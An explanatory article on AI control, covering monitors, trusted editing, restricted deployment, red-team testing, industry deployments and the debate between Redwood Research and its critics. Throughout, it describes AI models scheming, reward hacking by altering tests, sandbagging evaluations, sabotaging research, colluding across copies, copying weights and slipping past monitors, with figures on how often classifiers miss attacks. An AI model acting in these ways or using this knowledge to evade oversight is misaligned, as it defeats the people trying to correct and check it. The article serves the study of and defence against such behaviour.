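# AI control: keeping a possibly misaligned model's actions safe, and why long contexts make that hard

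## What AI control is

AI control is the set of measures a developer uses to try to keep an AI model's actions safe even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers developed the idea mainly for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

An engineer at an AI company might ask a coding agent to speed up the software that prepares training data for the company's next model. The agent reads the company's code, writes changes, runs tests, starts jobs on the company's computers and repairs whatever breaks. By the end of the day it has taken several hundred actions, and the engineer has looked at perhaps a dozen. The agent may well have done exactly what the engineer wanted. But nobody at the company can be sure of its aims, and the same access would let it plant a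 flaw in the code or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the company.

The day's work leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's inputs, chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts), actions and results. Developers measure a transcript's length in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a transcript of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A second model reading the transcript is limited by its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

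Some of the doubt about the agent's aims comes from its training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A model can score well without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training may therefore give a model habits or aims that nobody chose.

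Watching a trained model's behaviour does not remove the doubt about whether it is aligned, because the model could be scheming, or hiding unintended aims to pursue them later. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt write in Redwood Research's 2024 essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that whatever behaviour people observe, they have to worry that the model is acting that way to make them think it is aligned.

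### Control and alignment

Alignment means making a model's aims match what its developers and users intend. Control treats the model's aims as unknown and focuses on what the model is able to do. An alignment researcher at the company might change the coding agent's training so that it has no inclination to plant a flaw. A control researcher would assume that it might try, and would test whether the flaw could get past the company's checks. The company can do both, and then, as Redwood Research points out, a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail.

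The two also need different tests. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short statement of the research agenda, defines a model as under control if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned. To measure this without having to establish the model's goals, a developer appoints a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The red team looks for strategies by which the model could defeat the safety measures, trains the model to carry them out, and records how often a harmful action gets through. If the team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model is, and still fails, the model would probably fail too.

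Companies that take security seriously already treat their own staff in much this way. They assume that an outsider may have bribed or blackmailed some employee, and they design their systems so that one such person cannot do great harm.

A model can be misaligned without scheming. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a summary of a conference that the research organisation FAR.AI held with Redwood Research, describes "fitness seekers", Alex Mallen of Redwood's term for AIs that care mostly about scoring well on their current task. Such an AI might do sloppy work wherever checking is difficult, even without a long-term plan. Classic control tests assume the worse case, in which a model deliberately works against the safety measures over a long period.

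Engineers use the word "control" more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from Singapore AISI with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses it for any way of managing a running system so that it behaves as people want despite disturbances. A filter that stops a chatbot from sending abusive text counts as control in this sense. The narrower sense adds the assumption that the system may be trying to get around the filter.

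### Monitoring, trusted editing and restricted deployment

A monitor is a person or model that reviews an agent's work and flags or stops what looks dangerous. It might check each of the coding agent's commands before the command runs, or read the whole transcript that night. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm but delays every step, while checking afterwards avoids the delay but may come too late to prevent damage. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so Redwood Research proposes a fast, cheap automated monitor that reviews every action and refers doubtful ones to people before the agent continues. False alarms also take up the reviewers' time.

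How much a monitor can catch depends partly on the agent. An agent that writes out its plans in plain language is easier to monitor than one that acts without explanation. Monitorability is how well one can tell what a model is doing from its actions, reasoning and other evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) includes honest mistakes among the things good monitoring should catch, along with unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

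A monitor that is itself a model might also be scheming, and could let another model's harmful actions pass. Much of the early work on control therefore relied on a trusted model, one that people judge unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is less capable. Redwood Research gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as an example of a model too weak to be a plausible schemer. But a less capable monitor may understand less than the agent whose work it reviews.

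In trusted editing, a trusted model or a person corrects an agent's doubtful output before it takes effect, rather than only flagging it. Suppose a coding agent's change includes a few lines that open a network connection for no clear reason. A weaker, trusted model or an engineer rewrites those lines, and the rest of the change goes ahead. This can remove a flaw without anyone having to determine whether the agent planted it. Editing also tends to make the work worse. The company chose the stronger model because it does the job better, and each passage the weaker model rewrites loses some of that advantage. An engineer may do better than the weaker model but takes longer, and the agent may have to wait before continuing.

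Restricted deployment means limiting a model's tasks, tools, data and permissions. The company could let the coding agent read the data-preparation code and nothing else, cut off its internet access, and keep the weights on machines it cannot reach. Singapore AISI recommends a version of this called "least privilege", in which an agent has only the access its current task needs, the limits change with the task, and any wider access requires explicit permission. These limits work even if nobody notices an attack, since an agent cannot copy files it cannot open. They also make the agent less useful. Without internet access it cannot look up documentation, and if it must ask for each new permission, it has to wait for someone to reply. In the most restrictive case, a developer can keep its most capable model out of a kind of work altogether because nobody can check that work well enough.

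The measures can partly replace one another. A company that finds an agent's output hard to review can cut the agent's permissions, and one with a good monitor can grant more. Redwood Research still expects developers to want some oversight in almost every area where they use powerful models.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI discussed how to confine a dangerous system long before anyone had built one. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was impractical because an AI that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, within a few years of its own time, come up with advice that looked helpful but would also set it free. Others looked for designs that might work. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that would only answer questions. That same year, the computer scientist Roman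 Yampolskiy published a paper on making confinement leakproof.

Bostrom, a philosopher, brought this work together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book separates "capability control", which limits what an AI can do, from "motivation selection", which shapes what it wants. Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection. These authors were considering a superintelligence, a system far more able than any human, and saw a box as a temporary measure at best. A box tight enough to be safe would also make the system much less useful.

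Redwood Research, a nonprofit, named the research agenda in December 2023 with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*. Greenblatt and colleagues used simple programming tasks to study how a weaker trusted model could help people oversee a stronger untrusted one. In their 2024 essay, Shlegeris and Greenblatt agree with earlier sceptics that control will not hold for arbitrarily powerful systems. They limit their claim to an earlier period, when models are already dangerous and very useful but people can still contain them. Filan's 2024 podcast interview, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, brought the idea to a wider audience as a way to ensure that AI systems could not take over the world even if they were trying to.

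For some time the field consisted of scattered papers and blog posts and dedicated teams at UK AISI and Anthropic. By April 2026, according to *ControlConf 2026*, the field's second annual conference had drawn 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had described the controls their companies were running internally.

### What developers have in use

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitors are frontier models, among the most capable available, and they can read the agents' chain of thought. According to *ControlConf 2026*, as of May 2026 the company had reported no scheming but was detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes a system with several layers. The lowest layer is activation probes, small detectors that read a model's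 internal activity while it runs. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation. People respond at the end, and OpenAI says the system is meant to let them step in before an incident escalates.

Arrangements like this one are now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. Current practice thus differs from the early research in relying on frontier models as monitors. A frontier model understands more of what an agent is doing than a weaker model would, but a developer has less reason to assume that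 the monitor is not scheming.

The best documented product of this kind is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this was safe, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some switched the checks off. In auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each action in the user's place. Safe actions go ahead. When the classifier blocks a risky one, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The check may slightly increase the cost and delay of each action. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. It is also the default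 inside Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of the requests they saw, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic then commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

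The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at a real company, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The result is persuasive as a comparison with ordinary users clicking through requests. It does not show how auto mode would do against a scheming model, which would have reason to choose a command that looked harmless. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for scheming, came closer to that case by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it still missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

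### Three views of control

People who accept these definitions disagree about how much control can achieve and whether it is worth the effort. Redwood Research and others hold that developers should plan on some of their models being misaligned and build controls now. Critics who would prioritize alignment and the quality of AI-assisted safety research worry more about mistakes that could do damage without any scheming. Others think control could make matters worse, for instance by preventing a warning shot (a harmful but limited incident that alerts people to a larger danger), or that it may wrong the models themselves. Much of the disagreement is about what reinforcement learning does to models' aims and written reasoning, whether a person or a model can reliably read a very long transcript, whether review can keep up with the amount of work agents now produce, and what agents have done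 so far when companies have used them.

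## The case for planning on misaligned models

The case for control starts from the possibility that a company has tried to align its model and failed without knowing it. No test can yet rule this out. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, asks, if alignment fails, "how can we mitigate harm anyway?" People can make this argument without thinking misalignment is likely, because it rests on the view that a company cannot currently show that a powerful model is aligned and should therefore prepare to limit the harm if it is not.

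### Two failures instead of one

With controls in place, a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if the controls fail too. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that alignment fails and leaves the company with a scheming model, and that without controls such a model would always cause a catastrophe. The risk without controls is then 0.2. If the company adds controls that fail in a quarter of the cases where alignment has failed, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. If the controls fail in four-fifths of those cases, the risk is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is only a fifth lower than it would be without them.

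Most of the dispute is about that second number. It measures how often controls fail in the atypical cases where alignment has already failed. A company might have ended up with a scheming model because it was in a hurry, or because the model deceived its testers better than anyone thought possible. Either would also weaken its controls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for the most severe risks from AI, acknowledges that the monitors may also share the fault of the model they watch. Redwood Research based much of its optimism in 2024 on confidence that GPT-4 was not scheming. It wrote in its essay that the prospects would look much worse if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding.

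Even a careful company would have trouble measuring the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe. If its tests put that chance below 1%, Redwood Research thinks the true chance is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed an attack or the model may have hidden some of its abilities. With the same 0.2 chance of failed alignment, a test result of 1% implies a joint risk of 0.002, while the corrected range gives 0.01 to 0.04. So even if the tests understated the risk twentyfold, the controls would still have removed most of it. The 5% to 20% range is Redwood's judgement, and it applies to a company that runs these tests well and acts on the results.

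Control also uses people and money that could have gone to alignment, so it might raise the chance that alignment fails. If controls fail four times in five, they stop being worthwhile once that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.25, because the risk of both failing is then 0.2, the same as the original risk without controls. Controls that fail one time in four would still help if the chance of failed alignment rose to 0.7. Redwood Research expects control to be useful enough to justify at least about as much effort as alignment. It argued in 2024 that control was the much more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming models over the following eight years. Google DeepMind gives alignment more weight. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) call alignment the primary defence and control an additional layer.

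### What a model can do and what it wants

Suppose a tester leaves a model's weights unguarded where a coding agent will find them, and the agent ignores them. The agent may have no tendency to copy them, or it may have recognised the test. The tester can't tell which from the agent's behaviour, and repeating the test won't help if the agent is good at spotting tests.

It is easier to find out whether the agent could copy the weights if it tried than whether it would try, because a red team can make the attempt. According to *ControlConf 2026*, the most valuable thing about control is that it turns a question about alignment into one about capability.

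Redwood Research thinks a red team can match the first very useful models at finding attacks, because the team can think for weeks, use other AI systems for help, and know what the defences are. It can also fail, learn from the failure and try again, whereas a model that fails may get caught. A scheming model would have to work out a plan quickly, without knowing whether the situation was real, what the date was, or which other models would cooperate. Any apparent chance to do harm would probably be a test, since a developer can show a model vast numbers of fake opportunities.

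Some of those advantages may not last. The essay assumes that models can do little extended reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor could catch a model working out how to beat the defences. A model that could plan at length without writing anything would be closer to the red team's position. A model might also deliberately underperform when the company tests its abilities, which would make the defences look stronger than they are. Redwood Research expects that developers can reduce these problems but not fully solve them.

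Redwood Research wants the tests to treat the model almost as a black box, so that they don't rely on assumptions about how a schemer thinks. A technique gets credit if the model can't defeat it, not for relying on a theory of the model's internal structure. Google DeepMind is more willing to look inside the model in its own defences. Shah and Flynn expect that as models learn to hide their reasoning, defences will need to include analysing behaviour and perhaps inspecting the model's inner workings too.

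Control is appealing partly because the other ways to argue that a model is safe have limits. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, and Shah and colleagues describe four kinds. The simplest is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this was appropriate for the models of 2025 but might soon stop applying. Another is that the model must have learned the intended goal because of how it was trained, which is hard to show for situations that training did not cover. A third would require understanding the finished model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe, which they consider far off. The fourth is that people would notice a harmful action and correct it in time, and control tests can supply evidence for this. When a model becomes too capable for the first argument, a developer who wants to keep using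 it can still try to make the fourth.

### The compromised employee

A company that plans for bribed or blackmailed employees starts by listing who might attack it, including outsiders, contractors, customers and staff. It then chooses conditions that must hold, such as the model weights never leaving its servers, and tries to show that each kind of attacker would probably fail to break them even with the best available strategy. It can do this without knowing which employee has been compromised. Redwood Research wants AI companies to add their own models to the list of possible attackers.

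Google DeepMind has adopted the comparison in its AI Control Roadmap of June 2026, which treats AI agents inside the company as insider threats, much like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Shah and Flynn explain that the company adapted a standard catalogue of hackers' methods to AI agents so that its security staff can track particular attacks and run drills against them. It measures its monitoring by the share of agents' activity covered, the share of misaligned behaviour caught, and the time taken to respond. It plans to review low-risk, reversible actions after the fact and to block actions such as a major cyberattack before they happen. Four Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that a significant amount of the plan was already in place.

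The comparison with employees has limits, because some differences make agents harder to control and others make them easier. An agent can act much faster and on a much larger scale than a person. Companies usually give employees access according to their role, so a systems administrator can open files that a receptionist can't. Flynn pointed out that one agent may do the work of many roles, and that in an automated process it can be unclear whom the agent is working for. Flynn, like Singapore AISI, therefore wants an agent's permissions to change with its task. On the other hand, Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised tasks than employees, which would let a company fit each system's permissions more closely to its work. A company can also test a model repeatedly on the same situation, which it can't do with an employee.

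A bigger difficulty is that copies of a model may work together. When a company divides a job between two clerks and one is bribed, it can usually count on the other. In the worst case that control tests cover, every copy of the model has the same long-term goal and is willing to cooperate with the others, so dividing a job between two copies is a weaker safeguard than dividing it between two people.

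Sabotage also fits the comparison less well than theft. Copying the weights is a distinct act that someone might catch. An agent doing safety research could instead present flawed results and hide the flaws, so that the people using them come to the wrong conclusions. Shah gave Kahn this as an example of the subtler harm that Google DeepMind wants to catch, and the company's plan lists it among the hardest kinds to detect. Redwood Research's *Reading List* describes research sabotage as a threat that leads to disaster only through many failures, each of which is weak evidence of bad intent. A single poorly chosen experiment is probably not sabotage.

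### A limited period

Proponents want control to work long enough to get important research out of early powerful models. Redwood Research argues that as models improve, they will become both very dangerous and very useful before they become uncontrollable. It counts models as very useful if they can greatly reduce the risk from later models, probably by speeding up research about thirtyfold. While models are very useful but still controllable, a company could have ones it does not trust work on alignment, computer security, and ways to detect other dangerous systems.

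The first half of this argument is fairly strong. A model that can plan complicated research, write software and understand its own situation has most of what it would need to escape and gain influence. The second half, that such a model could still be controllable, is weaker. The essay argues that such research does not require abilities vastly beyond a human team's in hacking or persuasion, and that without them a model would struggle to get round all of a careful company's defences. The essay acknowledges that this belief is hard to justify briefly, because it comes mostly from thinking through many cases, each of which has some conditions under which the model would win.

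They also argue that a company would gain little by moving on quickly to stronger models. Suppose that 30 years of research at the ordinary human pace would supersede all earlier human work, and that setting up the controls takes three months. A model that speeds up research thirtyfold would finish in a year and three months, including the setup. One that speeds it up 3,000-fold would do the research in under four days, but the setup would still take three months, so the company would save at most a year by using the much more dangerous model.

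A company may have less than a year. In 2024 Redwood Research expected one to three years between the point when a few leading developers had such models and the point when other developers posed a large risk of their own. It also warned that a developer working as fast as possible might go from a useful model to an uncontrollable one in less than a year. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more recent plan, written for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. Safety research can begin before the company uses up that lead, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the fifteen months of work in the example above would be hard to fit in. A stronger model that gave a sixtyfold speed-up could shorten the work to nine months, but it would also be harder to control.

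By default, the plan has the company keep improving its models until they are capable enough to take over AI development and safety research. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to take over. Control has to keep working during this time. The plan also sets a ceiling at the most capable model that control can handle. Above it, the control measures either stop working or become too burdensome for the useful work they allow. Even below that ceiling, smarter models might not produce more research, because people would have to hold them back until they understood the results well enough to know the results were correct.

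No proponent expects the ceiling to disappear. Control depends on people and on weaker models that people trust. As the gap between them and the strongest model widens, people and trusted models lose the ability to check its work or test the defences properly. Redwood Research concludes that developers will eventually need models that don't scheme. Shah and colleagues also limit their plans to capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. They assume that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jump in ability from a modest increase in computing power or research effort. The argument depends on this assumption because a jump could carry a model past the ceiling before anyone had tested the defences against it.

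According to the newer plan, a takeover by misaligned AI may still be the most likely outcome, because the company has so little time, and real companies will probably act less reasonably than the plan recommends. This is consistent with the calculation at the start of this section, since a measure can remove a large part of a risk and still leave much of it.

### Most misbehaviour today is not scheming

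Proponents also concede that most of the misbehaviour companies now find is not adversarial. Google DeepMind used a trial monitoring system to review a million tasks done by coding agents. According to Shah and Flynn, most of the events it flagged involved no adversarial intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the request or been too eager to achieve what the user wanted. This is good evidence about ordinary errors, but it covers only what the system flagged, so it is weak evidence about a model that hides its actions well. Speakers at the April 2026 control conference broadly agreed that most of the risk still lay in the future.

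Preparing still makes sense because some harms are too large to learn from afterwards. Shah and colleagues recommend releasing most technologies in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They reject that approach for harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity, because the first such incident could be the catastrophe. They accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be impractical or unnecessary, or even to do harm.

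Some of this preparation already helps with accidents. Google DeepMind used what it learned from the million tasks to help build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its agents, so that the company can respond when the agent deletes data by accident. Experience with accidents may not prepare developers for a scheming model, though. At the conference, Aryan Bhatt argued that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if developers could no longer monitor models' written reasoning, or if models kept learning heavily while in use (*ControlConf 2026*). A monitor that a company had used for years could then stop working when the company most needed it.

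### What 25 experts told the UK government

*Loss of Oversight*, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2026, examines how oversight of AI might weaken. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on published research, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from frontier AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. They concluded that current oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are not mature enough to make up for the loss. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Some are under way, such as models getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour. Others would happen only if developers built models differently, for example by moving to systems that reason internally instead of in text.

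The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions but not its reasoning, combined with control measures, would be enough to prevent harm. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a developer who thinks this is enough can rely heavily on safeguards while the model is in use, but one who doubts it needs stronger evidence that the model is aligned before deploying it.

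The experts also disagreed about honeypots, staged situations meant to bring out a model's misaligned behaviour before its release. If developers learn little from honeypots, better evidence of alignment is hard to get, and they have more reason to rely on control. Someone who doubts both that evidence and control has no good grounds for using a powerful model in dangerous work.

The study takes a position between the two views on monitoring actions. In a longer summary, its lead author, Jordan Taylor, describes such monitoring as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient alone. It works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as sending the model's weights to an outside computer, and less well when the action is ambiguous, such as choosing a slightly worse experiment. The study recommends that developers combine control with monitoring of written reasoning, tests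 before release and methods that examine a model's internal activity. It also found that developers could probably have prevented some past oversight failures by using existing techniques.

Taylor personally rates present oversight as "pretty decent". When models deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them, sometimes because the model admits it. Taylor also suspects that researchers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming. The study estimates how likely each kind of erosion is before AI fully automates AI research, roughly the period in which proponents of control need it to work.

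## The case for putting alignment and research quality first

Some critics accept that control can stop attacks but dispute how far a company should rely on it. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes two uses of control. A company can add controls to a model it believes is aligned, in case that belief is wrong. It can also rely on controls to use a model it does not believe is aligned well enough.

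Leike supports adding controls as a backup. For example, a monitor can give each output a suspicion score, and discard the output or raise an alarm when the score is high. Leike considers this cheap, with "basically no downside". He doesn't think anyone can currently justify relying on controls to use an untrusted model, though this is more tempting because a company could then use its most capable models for alignment research before it had learned to align them.

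### How much a failed attack proves

A red team's test of a company's controls is only as good as its attack. Suppose the team trains a model to slip a harmful action past the monitor and the model fails. The model may lack the ability, or the team may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It may also have held back. Researchers call the work of drawing out everything a model can do "elicitation", and they have no reliable way to tell when they have finished, so another week of training might make the attack succeed.

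The red team's job is a little easier than this suggests. Leike points out that the team only has to estimate how well the model could do, not make it succeed. For some attacks, that is fairly simple. If the aim is to copy a protected file out of the system, the team can easily check whether an attempt worked, so it can reward the model for each success and let training bring out the skill.

Sabotaged research is much harder to test in this way. To reward a model for producing a misleading experiment, the team has to know which experiments would mislead experts and think of the kinds of sabotage worth trying. Leike describes how a monitor that learned from human judgements may overlook whatever the humans overlooked, while a human red team may never try those same things. The controls would then pass without anyone noticing that the test had missed them.

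How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the company would do without controls. Suppose it can't determine from its tests whether a scheming model would beat the controls 2% or 60% of the time, and that beating them would cause a catastrophe. If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is scheming, and would use it anyway, the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe from 2% to between 0.04% and 1.2%, which is an improvement in either case. If it instead puts the chance of scheming at 50%, and would otherwise leave the model switched off, using the model with controls adds a risk of between 1% and 30%. The company can't make a sensible decision until it narrows that range.

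Redwood Research assumes that the true risk is well above the measured one, but this only helps if the assumed gap is large enough. One of Leike's readers suggested giving the red team's model advantages that the real one won't have, such as a private place to reason and full knowledge of the defences. If the controls still hold, the company has some margin for error. If they fail, it can remove the advantages one at a time to learn which mattered. This would help most with attacks that people can score, and less with research sabotage, where the team may not recognise a successful attack.

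Leike would rather solve alignment and "build something that you can actually trust". A company that did this would be far better off than one with an untrusted model and good monitors. But it would still have to check that it had succeeded, and a tester who can't draw out a model's full abilities may not draw out its hidden aims either. Leike also wrote that control added little at the time because models did not yet pose much risk from misalignment, a reason that weakens as models improve. Another reader raised the scenario that most worries supporters of control, in which companies go ahead with powerful models whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Leike's argument is a good reason not to treat a passed control test as permission to use a model, but it gives less guidance to a company that expects its competitors to go ahead regardless.

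### Research that looks sound and is wrong

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks control addresses the smaller danger. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) begins with the plan to have the first very useful models do safety research. Wentworth expects those models to be about as capable as people and most of the danger to come from the superintelligence that follows. Many researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 2% to 20% because that is how likely they think early models are to scheme successfully. Wentworth finds those figures reasonable for that risk but thinks they leave out most of the total.

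In this view, the typical disaster doesn't require a hostile model. A company's alignment team asks an early model how to align a superintelligence. The model produces what Wentworth calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test the proposal by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. Its members have only worked on weaker systems and don't know what a good answer would look like. They conclude that they have solved the problem, and the company builds the superintelligence. If anyone then finds the mistake, it is too late to correct it.

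Several obvious precautions might not help. The team could ask the model to attack its own proposal, but an argument that satisfies these researchers is easier to find than a real solution, so a search will probably find it first. Showing that the model isn't scheming wouldn't show that its proposal would work. A researcher could design a test to tell real solutions from slop and accidentally measure something else. Wentworth also lists management failures. The company's leaders may only want to look responsible, or a large organisation may carry out a simplified version of a good idea, which may not work.

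Wentworth also doubts that methods developed for today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. Suppose progress comes from letting models reason for several orders of magnitude longer. The record of one system's reasoning would then be more like everything the members of a society wrote to each other than like one person's notes. Nobody could read a significant part of it, and spot checks would reveal little because the meaning of each passage would depend on so much of the rest. An accurate summary would help, but producing one would itself be a hard research problem.

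Even someone who could read the whole record might draw the wrong conclusion. In a record that large, some passage would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was aligned. The record could also make a misaligned system look aligned. A charity's staff may talk constantly about reducing poverty while the charity's work has different effects, and Wentworth expects the same gap between words and results in a very large system. The transcripts that companies review today are far shorter, but the problems with context and summaries begin well before a record is as large as a society's.

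### The exchange with Shlegeris

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied under the essay that it was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but "very unconvincing" as an argument that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. The 20% is a rough minimum, and Shlegeris offered no calculation for it. A proper estimate would need detailed forecasts, for example of whether escaped models would push companies into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. Shlegeris instead appeals to common sense, arguing that stopping early models from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, seems good in almost any future, and that sceptics should have to explain why it isn't.

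Shlegeris also described control more broadly than Wentworth had, to include getting useful research out of a model that is trying to spoil the work. Researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. Some of the methods might still reduce the risk from models that are "moderately superintelligent". Shlegeris is enthusiastic about work on getting good research out of a model that isn't scheming, but considers this a separate problem from control that probably needs different techniques. So Shlegeris roughly agrees with Wentworth that control doesn't cover the failure that worries Wentworth most.

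About eight months later, Wentworth added a comment to correct the impression that Shlegeris had answered the critique and was waiting for a response. The two had found their central disagreement, but neither had made a substantial case for his side in the exchange. Wentworth expects scheming by early powerful models to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

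Another reader put numbers on this, assuming a 10% chance that early models cause a disaster and a 99% chance that later ones do. The chance of avoiding disaster at both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control cuts the early risk to 5%, that chance rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were well worth funding, but on these figures spending on alignment produces eighteen times the improvement.

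Most of that difference comes from setting the later risk at 99%. If the later risk were also 10%, and the same money would halve it, the two kinds of spending would be equally valuable. The dispute over control's share of the effort is therefore partly about how dangerous the later systems will be and how much research can do to make them safer. The exchange contains strong opinions on both questions but very little evidence.

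Two other replies weaken Wentworth's case somewhat. One commenter argued that early models only have to help produce trustworthy AIs, somewhat better than human researchers, which could then take over the safety work. The early models wouldn't have to solve the alignment of a superintelligence themselves. A critic of control in the same thread agreed that this made the prospects much better, but still saw many open research questions. Another commenter argued that poor judgement and reckless leadership would ruin most kinds of safety research. Wentworth accepted that some other fields share these problems to some extent, but argued that a deep technical understanding would make it easier for companies and regulators to act well. That may be true, but it leaves open which field, if any, could make better use of control's 20%.

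### What people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this difference to work out where AI could safely take over. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Much of the field resembles ordinary experimental science, where people can repeat experiments or test predictions. Carlsmith puts mathematics in the same group because people have strong methods for checking proofs. The rest is conceptual research, which reviewers can judge only by thinking about it. The same is true of philosophy and long-range forecasting, where experts have a poor record of reaching agreement.

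Carlsmith is fairly hopeful because so much alignment research is experimental. A company could have AI do much of this work first, including experiments on how to check the conceptual research. For example, suppose researchers can mark physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third. They could train a model on the easiest level and test it on the next. Its performance there would be some evidence of how well it would do on the problems they can't mark. The method fails if the model is deliberately misleading them.

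Scheming makes the checking harder in another way. People who review a colleague's code usually rely on both what they can see in the code and their belief that the colleague is trying to do good work. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss a bug that someone took care to hide. If reviewers can't assume that a model is honest, their checks have to work without that assumption. A scheming model might also hold back good research it could have done. Carlsmith therefore treats bad research and scheming as obstacles to the same project, and adds a third, that companies may not give the work enough time, money and people.

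Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic about alignment research that is hard to check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that a company could persuade itself to deploy a dangerous successor even if no model is scheming. Researchers can't safely test an advanced model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the advanced model, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable.

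The same problem arises when a company combines many results into one assessment. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, together they may be worth little more than one result, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 and the probability at about 33%. A company that treated the results as independent could therefore be badly overconfident, even if each paper was correct given its assumptions.

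People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. Training a model to win human approval removes only the errors people notice. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, so a second opinion from another copy is less useful than one from a colleague. And AI can produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

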